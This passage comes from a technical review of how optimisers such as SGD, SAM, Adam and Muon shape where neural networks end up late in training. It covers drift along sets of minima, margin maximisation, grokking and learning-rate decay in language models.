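Momentum speeds up the drift. According to Damian and colleagues, the standard form of momentum raises λ by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at the usual β = 0.9. Each gradient also moves the parameters ten times as far in total, so the drift is about a hundred times faster than it would be at the same learning rate without momentum.

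The learning-rate schedule matters even more, because the total drift depends on the sum of η² over all steps. The network therefore drifts very little during a final phase at a tiny learning rate. In the WideResNet runs by Zhou and colleagues, the last 80 epochs, at a rate of 0.004, were 40% of the run but contributed only 0.2% of this sum. Even if the network came close to the set of minima only at epoch 60, those 80 epochs contributed only 5% of the sum from that point on.

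A gradual decay allows more movement. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the network drifts a third as far as it would in the same number of steps at the full rate. Seven-eighths of that movement happens in the first half of the decay.

Two papers try to use this drift when training on several machines. In Local SGD, each machine trains its own copy of the network for a number of steps before the machines average their copies. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) finds that this strengthens the drift compared with ordinary SGD. *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning* (2023) strengthens it further by making the number of steps between averages proportional to η^−2, where η is the learning rate. When the learning rate falls tenfold, each machine takes a hundred times as many steps between averages.

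### A case where the drift improves predictions

Li and colleagues proved that a lower trace means better predictions in one regression problem, though this does not hold for every problem. In this problem, each example has d input features, and the correct answer depends on only κ of them. The model gives feature j the weight uⱼ² − vⱼ², so it has 2d parameters and can fit the training data in many ways.

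When the features are random values of +1 or −1, the trace at a minimum is 4 times the sum of all uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given weight wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is lowest when either uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Minimising the trace therefore minimises the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians often minimise this sum deliberately, because doing so tends to set the weights of irrelevant features to zero.

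With label noise and a small enough learning rate, SGD finds the correct weights from almost any starting point, using on the order of κ ln d examples. Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the kernel regime, where the initial parameters are so large that training changes them by only a small fraction. For κ = 50 and d = 10,000, κ ln d is about 460.

In this problem, noise late in training can remove the effect of a bad initialisation. Gradient descent without noise also tends to find sparse solutions if it starts from small parameters, so the advantage of noise is that it doesn't need a small initialisation. The theorem allows a number of steps proportional to 1/η² but does not include a bound on how small η must be.

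### What SAM minimises near the set of minima

SAM can drift even without noise, because it takes an uphill step of length ρ. Wen and colleagues analysed this drift for very small ρ and η. The drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, and its direction depends on the batch size.

With the full dataset, SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Near the set of minima, the gradient gradually lines up with the sharpest direction, so SAM's uphill step measures curvature only in that direction. With one example per batch, SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian. At a minimum that fits the example, the example's loss curves in only one direction, and the average of these curvatures over all examples is the trace.

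Suppose one minimum has a single positive eigenvalue, equal to 10, and another has three, each equal to 6. Full-batch SAM favours the second, and single-example SAM favours the first. What SAM minimises at batch sizes in between remained open, because the gradient of a larger batch need not line up with the sharpest direction of that batch's loss.

Full-batch SAM's preference comes from a shortcut in its update rule. SAM computes the gradient at the uphill point without accounting for how the uphill step itself depends on the parameters. Wen and colleagues proved that an optimiser that avoided this shortcut and exactly minimised the loss at the uphill point would favour minima with a low *smallest* non-zero eigenvalue.

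A tenfold cut in the learning rate slows SGD's drift a hundredfold but SAM's only tenfold, so SAM's drift becomes stronger relative to SGD's late in training. It is still probably too slow to explain the large effect that Zhou and colleagues found from a few final epochs of SAM. In the uv model, full-batch SAM shrinks u² − v² by a factor of e in about 1/(2ηρ²) steps. That is 50,000 steps at their radius of 0.05 and final learning rate of 0.004, whereas five epochs of CIFAR-10 take about 2,000 steps with batches of 128. Escape through instability is a more likely explanation, although the constants for a real network could be very different.

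Those settings are also outside the full-batch theorem, which requires ρ to be much smaller than η. In the experiments, ρ was more than 12 times as large as η. *SAM operates far from home* (2023) argues that SAM can have strong effects throughout training by keeping the largest eigenvalues below the usual edge of stability.

### Adam drifts towards different solutions

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the drift equation to Adam and several related optimisers. Under label noise, the gradient noise for parameter i has a variance proportional to Hᵢᵢ, the curvature along that parameter's axis. Adam's running average of squared gradients settles near a multiple of Hᵢᵢ, and Adam divides each step by its square root. As a result, Adam drifts towards minima with a low value of

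√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + √H₃₃ + …

whereas SGD lowers the same sum without the square roots, which is the trace. If two parameters have curvatures of 9 and 1 at one minimum and 4.5 each at another, the traces are 10 and 9, so SGD prefers the second. The sums of square roots are 4 and 4.24, so Adam prefers the first.

This preference helps when the right solution is sparse. In the regression problem with κ = 50 and d = 10,000, Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. But Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix from noisy measurements. The two reached similar training errors, and Adam's solution had a lower sum of square roots but a higher trace and test error.

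If the same holds in larger networks, a late switch from SGD to Adam could start a new drift even after the weights had stopped moving under SGD, because the two optimisers generally settle at different points. Adam would still need to run for enough steps at a high enough learning rate for the effect to be visible.

The proof assumes that Adam's average of squared gradients changes as slowly as the parameters drift, so 1 − β₂ must be of order η². At the common settings of β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the average covers about 1,000 steps, while the drift takes about a million. The matrix experiments used these settings and still matched the prediction. The theorem's error bound is of order η^0.25. Ignoring constants, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the bound only from 0.32 to 0.18. The analysis does not cover Muon, and it excludes weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW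 either.

Without gradient noise, Adam may tend towards sharper solutions instead. Li, Wen and Lyu discuss an earlier result, covering a shorter period of training, that full-batch Adam does this when β₁ is smaller than β₂, as it usually is. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) studies how the noise from small batches changes this tendency.

### Ordinary batch noise can fade away

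Few people add random errors to their labels, so these results matter in practice only if ordinary batch noise has a similar effect. When a network fits every example exactly, it doesn't, because batch noise disappears and the drift stops. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) proves this in the limit of small steps. Label noise and dropout (randomly switching off neurons) move the parameters along the set of minima on different timescales, but ordinary batch noise causes no movement on either timescale.

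However, batch noise persists if the data cannot be fitted exactly. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is the same as running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with its target slightly too high and once slightly too low. No network can fit both copies, so the gradients of the individual examples never all reach zero.

Text, which is never fully predictable, has the same property. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proved that SGD with ordinary batch noise favours flatter minima in language models. It also found, on simplified datasets, that continuing to train after the loss had converged changed performance on later tasks, although the pretraining loss stayed the same.

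### Models that are still learning

Large language models usually stop training before they reach a set of minima. In the simple valley, this means that the floor itself still slopes. If g is the slope of the floor, the average movement along it is

−η(g + ¼ηc·a′(y))

per step. The noise now acts like a penalty on curvature, with a weight proportional to the learning rate. It competes with the ordinary slope of the loss, and the network moves towards flatter regions only where the penalty is stronger.

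Lowering the learning rate tenfold slows the movement due to the slope by a factor of ten and the movement due to noise by a factor of a hundred. The decay phase therefore weakens the preference for flatness relative to the preference for low training loss. A network that noise had kept in a flatter part of the valley could then move to a sharper part with lower loss. This movement would be in the opposite direction from the drift after zero loss.

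## Theory: how classifiers keep changing after they fit the data

The drift along a set of minima can occur only if those minima are at finite parameter values. Cross-entropy loss usually has no such minima once a classifier has fitted its data. The weights keep growing instead, and the optimiser influences the direction in which they grow.

### Why the weights keep growing

A classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a number f(x) from the input x and predicts the class from its sign. Let q be the true label times f(x). When the prediction is correct, q is positive, and it is larger the more confident the classifier is. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^−q), and it keeps falling as q grows.

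Suppose a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, gets every training example right. Doubling w doubles every q and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. But the classifier's answers stay the same, because they depend only on the sign of f(x), and so only on the direction of w.

With a single weight w and a single example whose input is 1, each step of gradient descent raises w by about ηe^−w once w is large, where η is the learning rate. The weight therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the loss falls like 1/t. Each further unit of w takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

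With many examples, the gradient is a sum of the inputs, each weighted by about e^−q. An example with q = 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with q = 20. As w grows, the examples with the smallest q come to dominate the gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that, for linear classifiers, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest q after w is scaled to length 1. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the learning rate if that is small enough. Under squared loss, however, gradient descent stops at a solution that depends on where it started.

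### How slowly the direction settles

According to the theorem, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Because the first term grows and the remainder doesn't, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t. The logarithm is 6.9 at a thousand steps and 13.8 at a million. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only halves the error, while the training loss falls a thousandfold. Halving the error again would take until step 10¹².

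The same paper includes a long training run of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation.

| Epochs | Training loss | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Over the last 3,600 epochs, the validation error fell by 0.2 percentage points while the validation loss rose by half. Growing weights make the classifier more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, and a confident wrong answer has a high loss. Anyone who stopped this run when the validation loss began to rise would have missed the later, slower fall in errors.

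Convergence is slow because the gradient vanishes, so larger steps can speed it up. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models with exponential loss, raising the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the convergence rate to ln t/√t. By that formula, the error falls about 16-fold between a thousand and a million steps, instead of twofold. Ordinary training schedules instead lower the learning rate late in training.

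### The margin in deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Networks with L layers, no bias terms and ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) have this property. For these networks, the margin is the smallest q divided by the L-th power of the length of the parameter vector.

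The uv model has L = 2. With one example of input 1 and label +1, its margin is uv/(u² + v²), which is largest when u = v. Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps u² − v² constant under logistic loss too, but now both parameters keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1. At a starting point of u = 2 and v = ½, the margin is 0.24. When uv reaches 5, the margin has risen to 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

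Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases and approaches the true margin. They also proved that any direction in which the parameters settle satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In a deep network, many directions can satisfy these conditions without having the largest possible margin, or even the largest margin among nearby directions. The theorem therefore does not rule out that early training affects which of these directions the network approaches.

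Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With SGD at a constant learning rate, it reached a margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. With a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, it reached 0.0012, by which point the training loss was below 10^−800, too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. They also found that longer training made networks noticeably more resistant to small changes in the input, which is one practical reason to care about the margin.

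These results for gradient descent leave out two features of ordinary training, batch noise and the kinks in ReLU neurons, where the gradient has no defined value and software has to assign one. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) included both in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* and proved that SGD with a constant learning rate also brings the direction of the parameters to points that satisfy the first-order conditions. The L-th power of the parameters' length again grows like ln t.

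SGD normally needs a falling learning rate to settle, but a constant one is enough here because, as the weights grow and the gradients shrink, each step changes the direction of the weights by less. The constant learning rate therefore affects the direction as a decaying one would, and batch noise averages out. Schechtman and Schreuder assume that the margin eventually stays above some positive value. They do not prove that SGD keeps it there, and a noisy step could in principle make the network misclassify an example again.

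### A different margin for each optimiser

The margin depends on how one measures the size of the parameters. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved that each optimiser in a large family raises the margin defined by its own measure of size.

Steepest descent is a family of optimisers. Each member takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps up to a given size, and the members differ in how they measure size. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length. Sign descent uses the largest change to any one parameter, so it changes every parameter by the same amount. Coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes, so it changes only the parameter with the steepest slope.

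A linear classifier with one training example, x = (1, 2) with label +1, shows the effect. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weight vector w along (1, 2), sign descent moves it along (1, 1) and coordinate descent moves it along (0, 1). The table gives w·x divided by each measure of the size of w.

| Optimiser | Direction | Euclidean margin | Largest-coordinate margin | Sum-of-coordinates margin |
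|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each optimiser's classifier has the largest margin by that optimiser's own measure. The classifiers also disagree on new inputs. For (1, −0.7), gradient descent's classifier outputs −1 and sign descent's outputs +1.

An idealised Muon, with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum, also belongs to this family. It measures the size of a weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the theorem predicts that it raises the spectral margin, which is the margin computed with this measure of size. Tsilivis and colleagues did not test Muon itself, but they tested this case with Shampoo, an older optimiser that is spectral descent when it keeps no running averages. On two MNIST digits, Shampoo reached a larger spectral margin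 than gradient descent or Adam.

The theorem covers infinitely small steps on the same kind of network that Lyu and Li studied. It starts to apply as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so it seems to predict that changing the optimiser at that point will change the solution. Tsilivis and colleagues ran this experiment, training a network on random data labelled by a smaller "teacher" network with few non-zero weights. Coordinate descent suits this task because it favours sparse weights, and networks trained with it throughout did best.

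Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent once the network had fitted the data improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent throughout. Switching to sign descent left test accuracy about the same or slightly worse. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that early training matters a great deal for test accuracy here. However, the runs that switched to coordinate descent ended with a smaller sum-of-coordinates margin than the runs that never switched, so the experiment does not show whether a larger margin would have improved test accuracy.

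Such a switch may be weak because the weights grow only logarithmically. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent, the size of a linear classifier's weights is proportional to ln 1,000. If the next optimiser's steps also shrink with the gradient, it will take until roughly step 1,000,000 to add as much again. Adam and Muon rescale their steps, so switching to either could change the direction of the weights much faster.

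### Adam's margin depends on the learning-rate schedule

Theories of Adam used to differ on which margin it maximises. Some papers proved that Adam ends up maximising the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, because they kept the constant ε in Adam's denominator, which is usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are far smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Other papers set ε to zero and found that Adam maximises the largest-coordinate margin, as sign descent does.

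Tsilivis and colleagues saw both effects in one run on the two MNIST digits. Adam first raised the largest-coordinate margin. Once the training loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷, it began to lower that margin and slowly raise the Euclidean one.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that even with ε = 0, Adam often does not behave like sign descent. In their analysis, the learning rate is proportional to t^α, so it is constant when α = 0 and decays when α is negative. The outcome depends on α and on the network's depth L.

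The explanation is that Adam's step size depends on whether its denominator √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients, can shrink as fast as the gradient. Each step can reduce v by at most a factor of β₂, and so √v by at most a factor of √β₂, which is a 0.05% reduction at β₂ = 0.999. If the gradient shrinks more slowly than this, √v stays close to the gradient's magnitude, and each parameter moves by about η in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the gradient shrinks faster, old gradients dominate √v and the steps become smaller than η.

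The first boundary is the point at which the learning rate decays too quickly for the gradient to shrink that fast. For the loss to fall by a fixed proportion per step, the smallest q must grow in proportion to t. Since q grows as the L-th power of the weights, the weights must grow like t^(1/L), at a speed proportional to t^(1/L − 1). If the learning rate decays faster than this, the weights can't grow quickly enough, even with full-size steps. So when α is below 1/L − 1, Adam behaves like sign descent and is biased towards the largest-coordinate margin.

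Above this boundary, Adam's steps shrink relative to η by a factor of t^−ζ, where ζ = α − (1/L − 1). Each new gradient's contribution to v, relative to v's current value, shrinks like t^−2ζ. If ζ is at most ½, these contributions add up without limit, and new gradients eventually outweigh the old ones. If ζ is greater than ½, their total is finite, and the early gradients have a lasting effect on v. The second boundary is therefore at α = 1/L − ½.

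For a network of depth 4, the boundaries are −0.75 and −0.25.

| α at depth 4 | Example | Adam's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | t^−0.8 | Largest-coordinate margin |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | 1/√t | Largest-coordinate margin, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| Above −0.25 | Constant rate | No universal regulariser |

A universal regulariser is a single measure of parameter size for which every run, on any dataset, ends at a first-order solution to the problem of minimising that measure while keeping every q at 1 or more. Gradient descent has one, the squared Euclidean length. In the last regime, which includes constant learning rates at any depth above 2, Gronich and Vardi proved that no useful universal regulariser exists for linear networks with one neuron per layer. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every convex measure, including the square of every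 norm.

The proof uses datasets of two examples and varies only the starting parameters. Large early gradients fix the ratios between the parameters' denominators for the rest of the run. Depending on the starting parameters, the weights can settle in any direction within a whole region. Each run still maximises a margin, in the first-order sense, but it is a Euclidean margin that scales each parameter separately, by factors that depend on the run's own history. Under a constant learning rate, early training therefore partly determines what late training is biased towards, however long the run lasts.

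Gronich and Vardi tested this on three-layer ReLU networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones in 1,024 MNIST images. The boundaries at this depth are about −0.67 and −0.17, and the tests used α = −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. Gronich and Vardi started from very small weights, set ε to zero and trained until the training loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The largest-coordinate margin was highest for α = −0.7, intermediate for −0.5 and −0.3, and small and falling for −0.1 and 0.

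With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and an ordinary starting point, the margins for most of training were similar to those with ε = 0. Later, as ε became dominant, the Euclidean margin rose, and the largest-coordinate margin fell in the runs with the fastest-decaying rates. The schedules still ranked in the same order by largest-coordinate margin when training ended, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps.

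The analysis uses the full dataset at every step and treats time as continuous. It also omits weight decay, which would stop the weights from growing forever. Gronich and Vardi cite a separate result that the weights AdamW settles on satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every parameter kept within a fixed bound.

### SAM before the limit

SAM also has a margin bias, but a very simple model shows that the classifier it converges to can be a poor guide to its behaviour earlier in training. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own chain of L weights, whose product is the feature's coefficient. With L = 1, SAM converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent.

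With L = 2 and a single example, (1, 2), gradient descent produces a classifier that relies almost entirely on the second, larger feature. Moon and colleagues first analysed a variant of SAM whose uphill step changes every parameter by ρ. If all the weights are positive, this step lowers each by ρ. A weight above ρ stays positive, and the gradient at the uphill point makes its partner in the chain grow. A weight below ρ becomes negative, so the gradient there makes its partner shrink.

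Suppose ρ = 1, both weights for the smaller feature start at 1.5, and both weights for the larger feature start at 0.5. The larger feature's coefficient goes to zero, and the classifier ends up relying on the smaller feature alone. If every weight starts below ρ, all the coefficients go to zero and the network learns nothing.

Standard SAM, whose uphill step has a fixed total length, converges to the same direction as gradient descent if its loss goes to zero. But before that, the classifier can rely mainly on the smaller feature and shift to the larger one only as training continues. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the step's fixed length. While the weights are small, the step is relatively large and weakens the larger feature most. Its effect shrinks as the weights grow. Two SAM runs that stop at different times can therefore rely on different features, even though both are converging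 to the same direction.

For the first variant, the theorem also implies that switching to SAM late would do little in this model, because SAM cannot remove the larger feature once gradient descent has raised its weights above ρ. This does not match the strong effect of late SAM in image networks, but the analysis uses infinitely small steps, so it leaves out escape through instability.

### When test accuracy jumps late

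In all these cases the classifier changes gradually after it has fitted its data, but the change can also be sudden. In 2022, Power and colleagues described a sudden change they called grokking. They trained neural networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. The networks soon got every training example right but did little better than guessing on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples jumped to nearly 100%.

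In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced the jump with a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of all pairs of numbers. They used gradient descent on the full training set, with weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped after about ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay each delayed the jump. Without weight decay, test accuracy still reached 100% eventually, but it rose gradually.

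They then proved that such a jump happens when the optimiser's bias changes during training. Let s be the scale of the starting weights and λ the strength of weight decay. When s is large, the network starts in the kernel regime and fits the data with only a tiny change in the direction of its weights, much as a linear model with fixed features would. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights roughly like s·e^−λt, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At about

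t = (ln s)/λ,

the weights are no longer large, and the network can fit the data only by changing their direction substantially. It then moves towards a solution with a large margin, or with small weights if the loss is squared error. As s grows, the transition becomes short compared with the wait before it, which explains why the jump looks sudden.

The proof assumes large starting weights, weak but non-zero weight decay, and infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the network is smooth, that its output scales as a power of its parameters, and that this output is zero at the start.

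In one example, the data has 100,000 input features, of which only three matter, and there are 256 training examples. Early in training, the network reaches the solution that maximises the Euclidean margin, which needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to generalise. Later it reaches the one that maximises the sum-of-coordinates margin, which needs only on the order of 3² × ln 100,000, or about 100. With 256 examples, the network therefore generalises only late in training. In another example, a model was trained to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about ten steps and got the rest right after about a million.

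The late bias can also make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues built a dataset that suits the Euclidean margin but not the sum-of-coordinates margin. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, but after much more training it fell to nearly 50%, the level of chance, which they called "misgrokking". So whether a late bias helps depends on the data as well as the optimiser.

Grokking is evidence that a network can change completely after it has fitted its training data, but weaker evidence about implicit bias, because weight decay, an explicit penalty, drives the late change in this proof. Lyu and colleagues suggest that margin maximisation or a fall in sharpness could also bias late training without weight decay, though the transition might be less sudden.

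### Other explanations of grokking, and faster optimisers

Several other explanations of grokking compete with this one. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) treats the delay as the time a noisy optimiser takes to wander from a set of memorising solutions to a set of generalising ones. Lyu and colleagues saw grokking with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, so noise can't be necessary for grokking, though it may well affect the timing.

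*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to the time the weights take to shrink, which is close to Lyu and colleagues' account. In its comparison, networks grokked in all five runs with AdamW and in none with SGD. This does not show that networks trained with SGD cannot grok, because at the settings used, weight decay was so strong that the SGD networks never fitted the training data.

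*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes two earlier findings about which part of the gradient causes the delay. In one study, amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient made grokking more than 50 times faster. In another, networks generalised much sooner after the removal of the part of the gradient that points along the weights and so only changes their size. Both findings suggest that the long delay comes from the usual update rules rather than the task.

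Muon also shortens the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), networks reached 95% validation accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) removed parts of Muon one at a time and found that the speed-up comes from orthogonalising the updates, not from the way Muon scales them. Networks trained with AdamW solved the task using a few frequencies (waves that repeat as the numbers wrap around), while those trained with orthogonalising optimisers used many and ended with smaller weights.

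According to that paper, the ranking of optimisers can also reverse depending on whether one records when a network first passes the accuracy threshold or also requires the network to stay above it. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) shows why this matters. Networks trained with Muon and AdamW both fitted the training set between steps 200 and 800. In the successful runs, they then took an average of 12,544 more steps to generalise with Muon and 30,100 with AdamW.

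But the Muon runs were unstable afterwards. On subtraction modulo 113, test accuracy under Muon fell below 95% at 18 later checks, once to 1.5%, while the AdamW run never fell below 95%. No Muon setting in the study was fully stable. AdamW also had unstable settings, and its fastest one ended near chance in all five runs. So a network that has just grokked may not have reached the final state that the margin theorems describe, and whether it works at all can depend on when training stops.

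### Whether training gets this far

The margin starts to rise as soon as a network fits its data, so the bias can affect ordinary training even if no run comes close to the limit. Its effect at the end of training may be small, though. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. If the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, the last tenth of those steps reduces it by about 1%, and a lower learning rate would make that reduction even smaller.

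Adam could in principle go further. Gronich and Vardi proved that above the first boundary, its training loss is eventually multiplied by about √β₂ at each step, whatever the schedule. Their measurements matched this closely. At β₂ = 0.999, the loss halves about every 1,400 steps and would fall from 1 to 10⁻⁷ in about 32,000 steps. Gradient descent would need millions of steps, because its loss falls like 1/t.

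In practice, other parts of the training recipe usually prevent this. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, data augmentation keeps presenting altered images, and the learning rate falls to almost zero. Even Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 1,000-epoch runs ended with a training loss far above 10⁻⁷. The small tasks used to study grokking are the main exception, because researchers deliberately keep training long after the network has fitted its data.

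These theorems start from a classifier that already fits its training data, a point large language models do not reach. Text is not fully predictable, so too much confidence in one continuation raises the loss on the others, and growing the weights forever does not keep lowering the loss. Any bias that appears in these models while the learning rate falls must have another source.

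## Measurements of language models while the learning rate is lowered

When a language model trains on a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and stays higher than in a comparable run with a cosine schedule. Once the learning rate starts to fall, usually in the last 10% to 20% of steps, the loss drops sharply and often ends below the cosine run's. The decay phase may find a better solution, or it may only reveal progress made earlier in training.

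### The river-valley account

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues mostly for the second reading. It describes the loss as a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. At a high learning rate, the network travels quickly along the floor while gradient noise bounces it between the walls. The measured loss is the height of the floor plus the extra height from the bouncing. When the rate falls, the network settles towards the floor, and its earlier progress becomes visible in the loss.

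Two directions are enough to show this. Let

L(x, y) = ½ax² − gy,

where x is the distance from the floor, a is the curvature of the walls, y is the position along the floor and g is the floor's downward slope. Each step of SGD moves the network ηg along the floor, which lowers the loss by ηg². Across the valley, noise and the pull back to the floor balance as they did under label noise, except that the variance of the gradient noise, σ², no longer depends on the curvature. The bouncing then adds, on average,

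ησ² / (2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/4

to the loss. At small rates the curvature cancels, because steeper walls also hold the network closer to the floor. The bouncing therefore depends on the current learning rate, while the distance travelled depends on the sum of the rates over all steps.

The table shows three runs of 700 steps with a = 10, g = 0.1 and σ² = 40. All three start on the floor at a loss of zero.

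| Learning rate | Change along the floor | Bouncing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | −0.070 | +0.105 | +0.035 |
| 0.001 throughout | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| 0.01 for 500 steps, then 0.001 | −0.052 | +0.012 | −0.040 |

At step 500, the third run looked worse than the second, with a loss of 0.055 compared with 0.005. Its loss then fell by 0.095 over the next 200 steps, and only 0.002 of that came from movement along the floor.

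Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of steep directions, assuming a straight river, equal noise in every steep direction and no noise along the river. Their formula gives ησ²/2 per steep direction, twice the value calculated above, but the account depends only on the proportionality to η.

*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) shows that momentum raises the highest usable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9. At a given learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along a flat, slowly turning river, so it helps there mainly by allowing larger steps.

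### Loss along lines between checkpoints

To look for the valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between these two checkpoints. They also started a branch from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the start to the end of that decay.

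Bouncing would produce the dip, because if two checkpoints have independent displacements from the floor, their midpoint has half their average squared displacement and so half the bouncing loss. The loss falls steadily along the other line, so the decay did not carry the network over a barrier, at least on that line.

*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports the same two shapes in a language model with 160 million parameters and in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers used AdamW for both. The language model trained on 3 billion tokens, less than one pass through its data. The image network made 50 passes through its data, and the researchers deliberately stopped training before it fitted every image.

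Wen and colleagues trace the steep walls of the loss landscape to differences in how predictable the next token is. In their simplified model, which learns the names of residents of different cities, the trace of the Hessian (a measure of curvature) for one city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. A city where 99% of residents share one name and 1% share another has a trace of about 0.02, while a city split evenly between two names has a trace of 0.5. Predictable text would therefore form the gentle floor and ambiguous text the steep walls.

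They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities. Lowering the learning rate helped most on cities with varied names (the rank correlation between improvement and variety was 0.39), while the most predictable group did slightly worse than under a constant rate. So the decay changed which predictions improved as well as the average loss. But image classifiers don't predict a next token, so either the explanation would have to extend to ambiguity in image labels, or something else must also create the walls.

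The loss curve alone is weak evidence for a river valley. Belloni and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a bound from convex optimisation theory closely reproduced a language model's loss curve without assuming a river valley. They tested a condition related to convexity along the paths of their own two networks, and it held at nearly every point they sampled. The two-direction example above is also convex. A large gap in curvature between the walls and the floor distinguishes the river-valley account, and only measurements of the surface can test for it.

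### How the decay changes the result

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found clear differences between models depending on how the learning rate was lowered to zero. They trained a model with 210 million parameters for 26,400 steps and then ran many versions of the last 6,600 steps from that checkpoint. The differences suggest that decay does more than uncover earlier progress, since that alone should give nearly the same model every time.

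For each shape of decay, they repeated the run with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models' weights. They define the bias as the gap between the averaged model's loss and that of a better reference model, which came from much longer cooldowns. The variance is how much worse the individual models are than the averaged model. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias and higher variance, as expected if high rates bring both more progress and more scatter.

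The best shapes balanced the two. One immediately cut the learning rate to 70% of its constant value, then lowered it linearly to zero. Another, based on a square root, had nearly the same curve and result.

AdamW's settings mattered about as much as the shape of the learning-rate cooldown. Raising β₁ from 0.9 to about 0.97 and β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.985, for the cooldown only, made the worst shape almost as good as the best shape at the usual settings. Raising β₂ alone also helped. These late choices measurably affected validation loss, but the experiments did not compare models of equal loss, as a strict test of implicit bias would.

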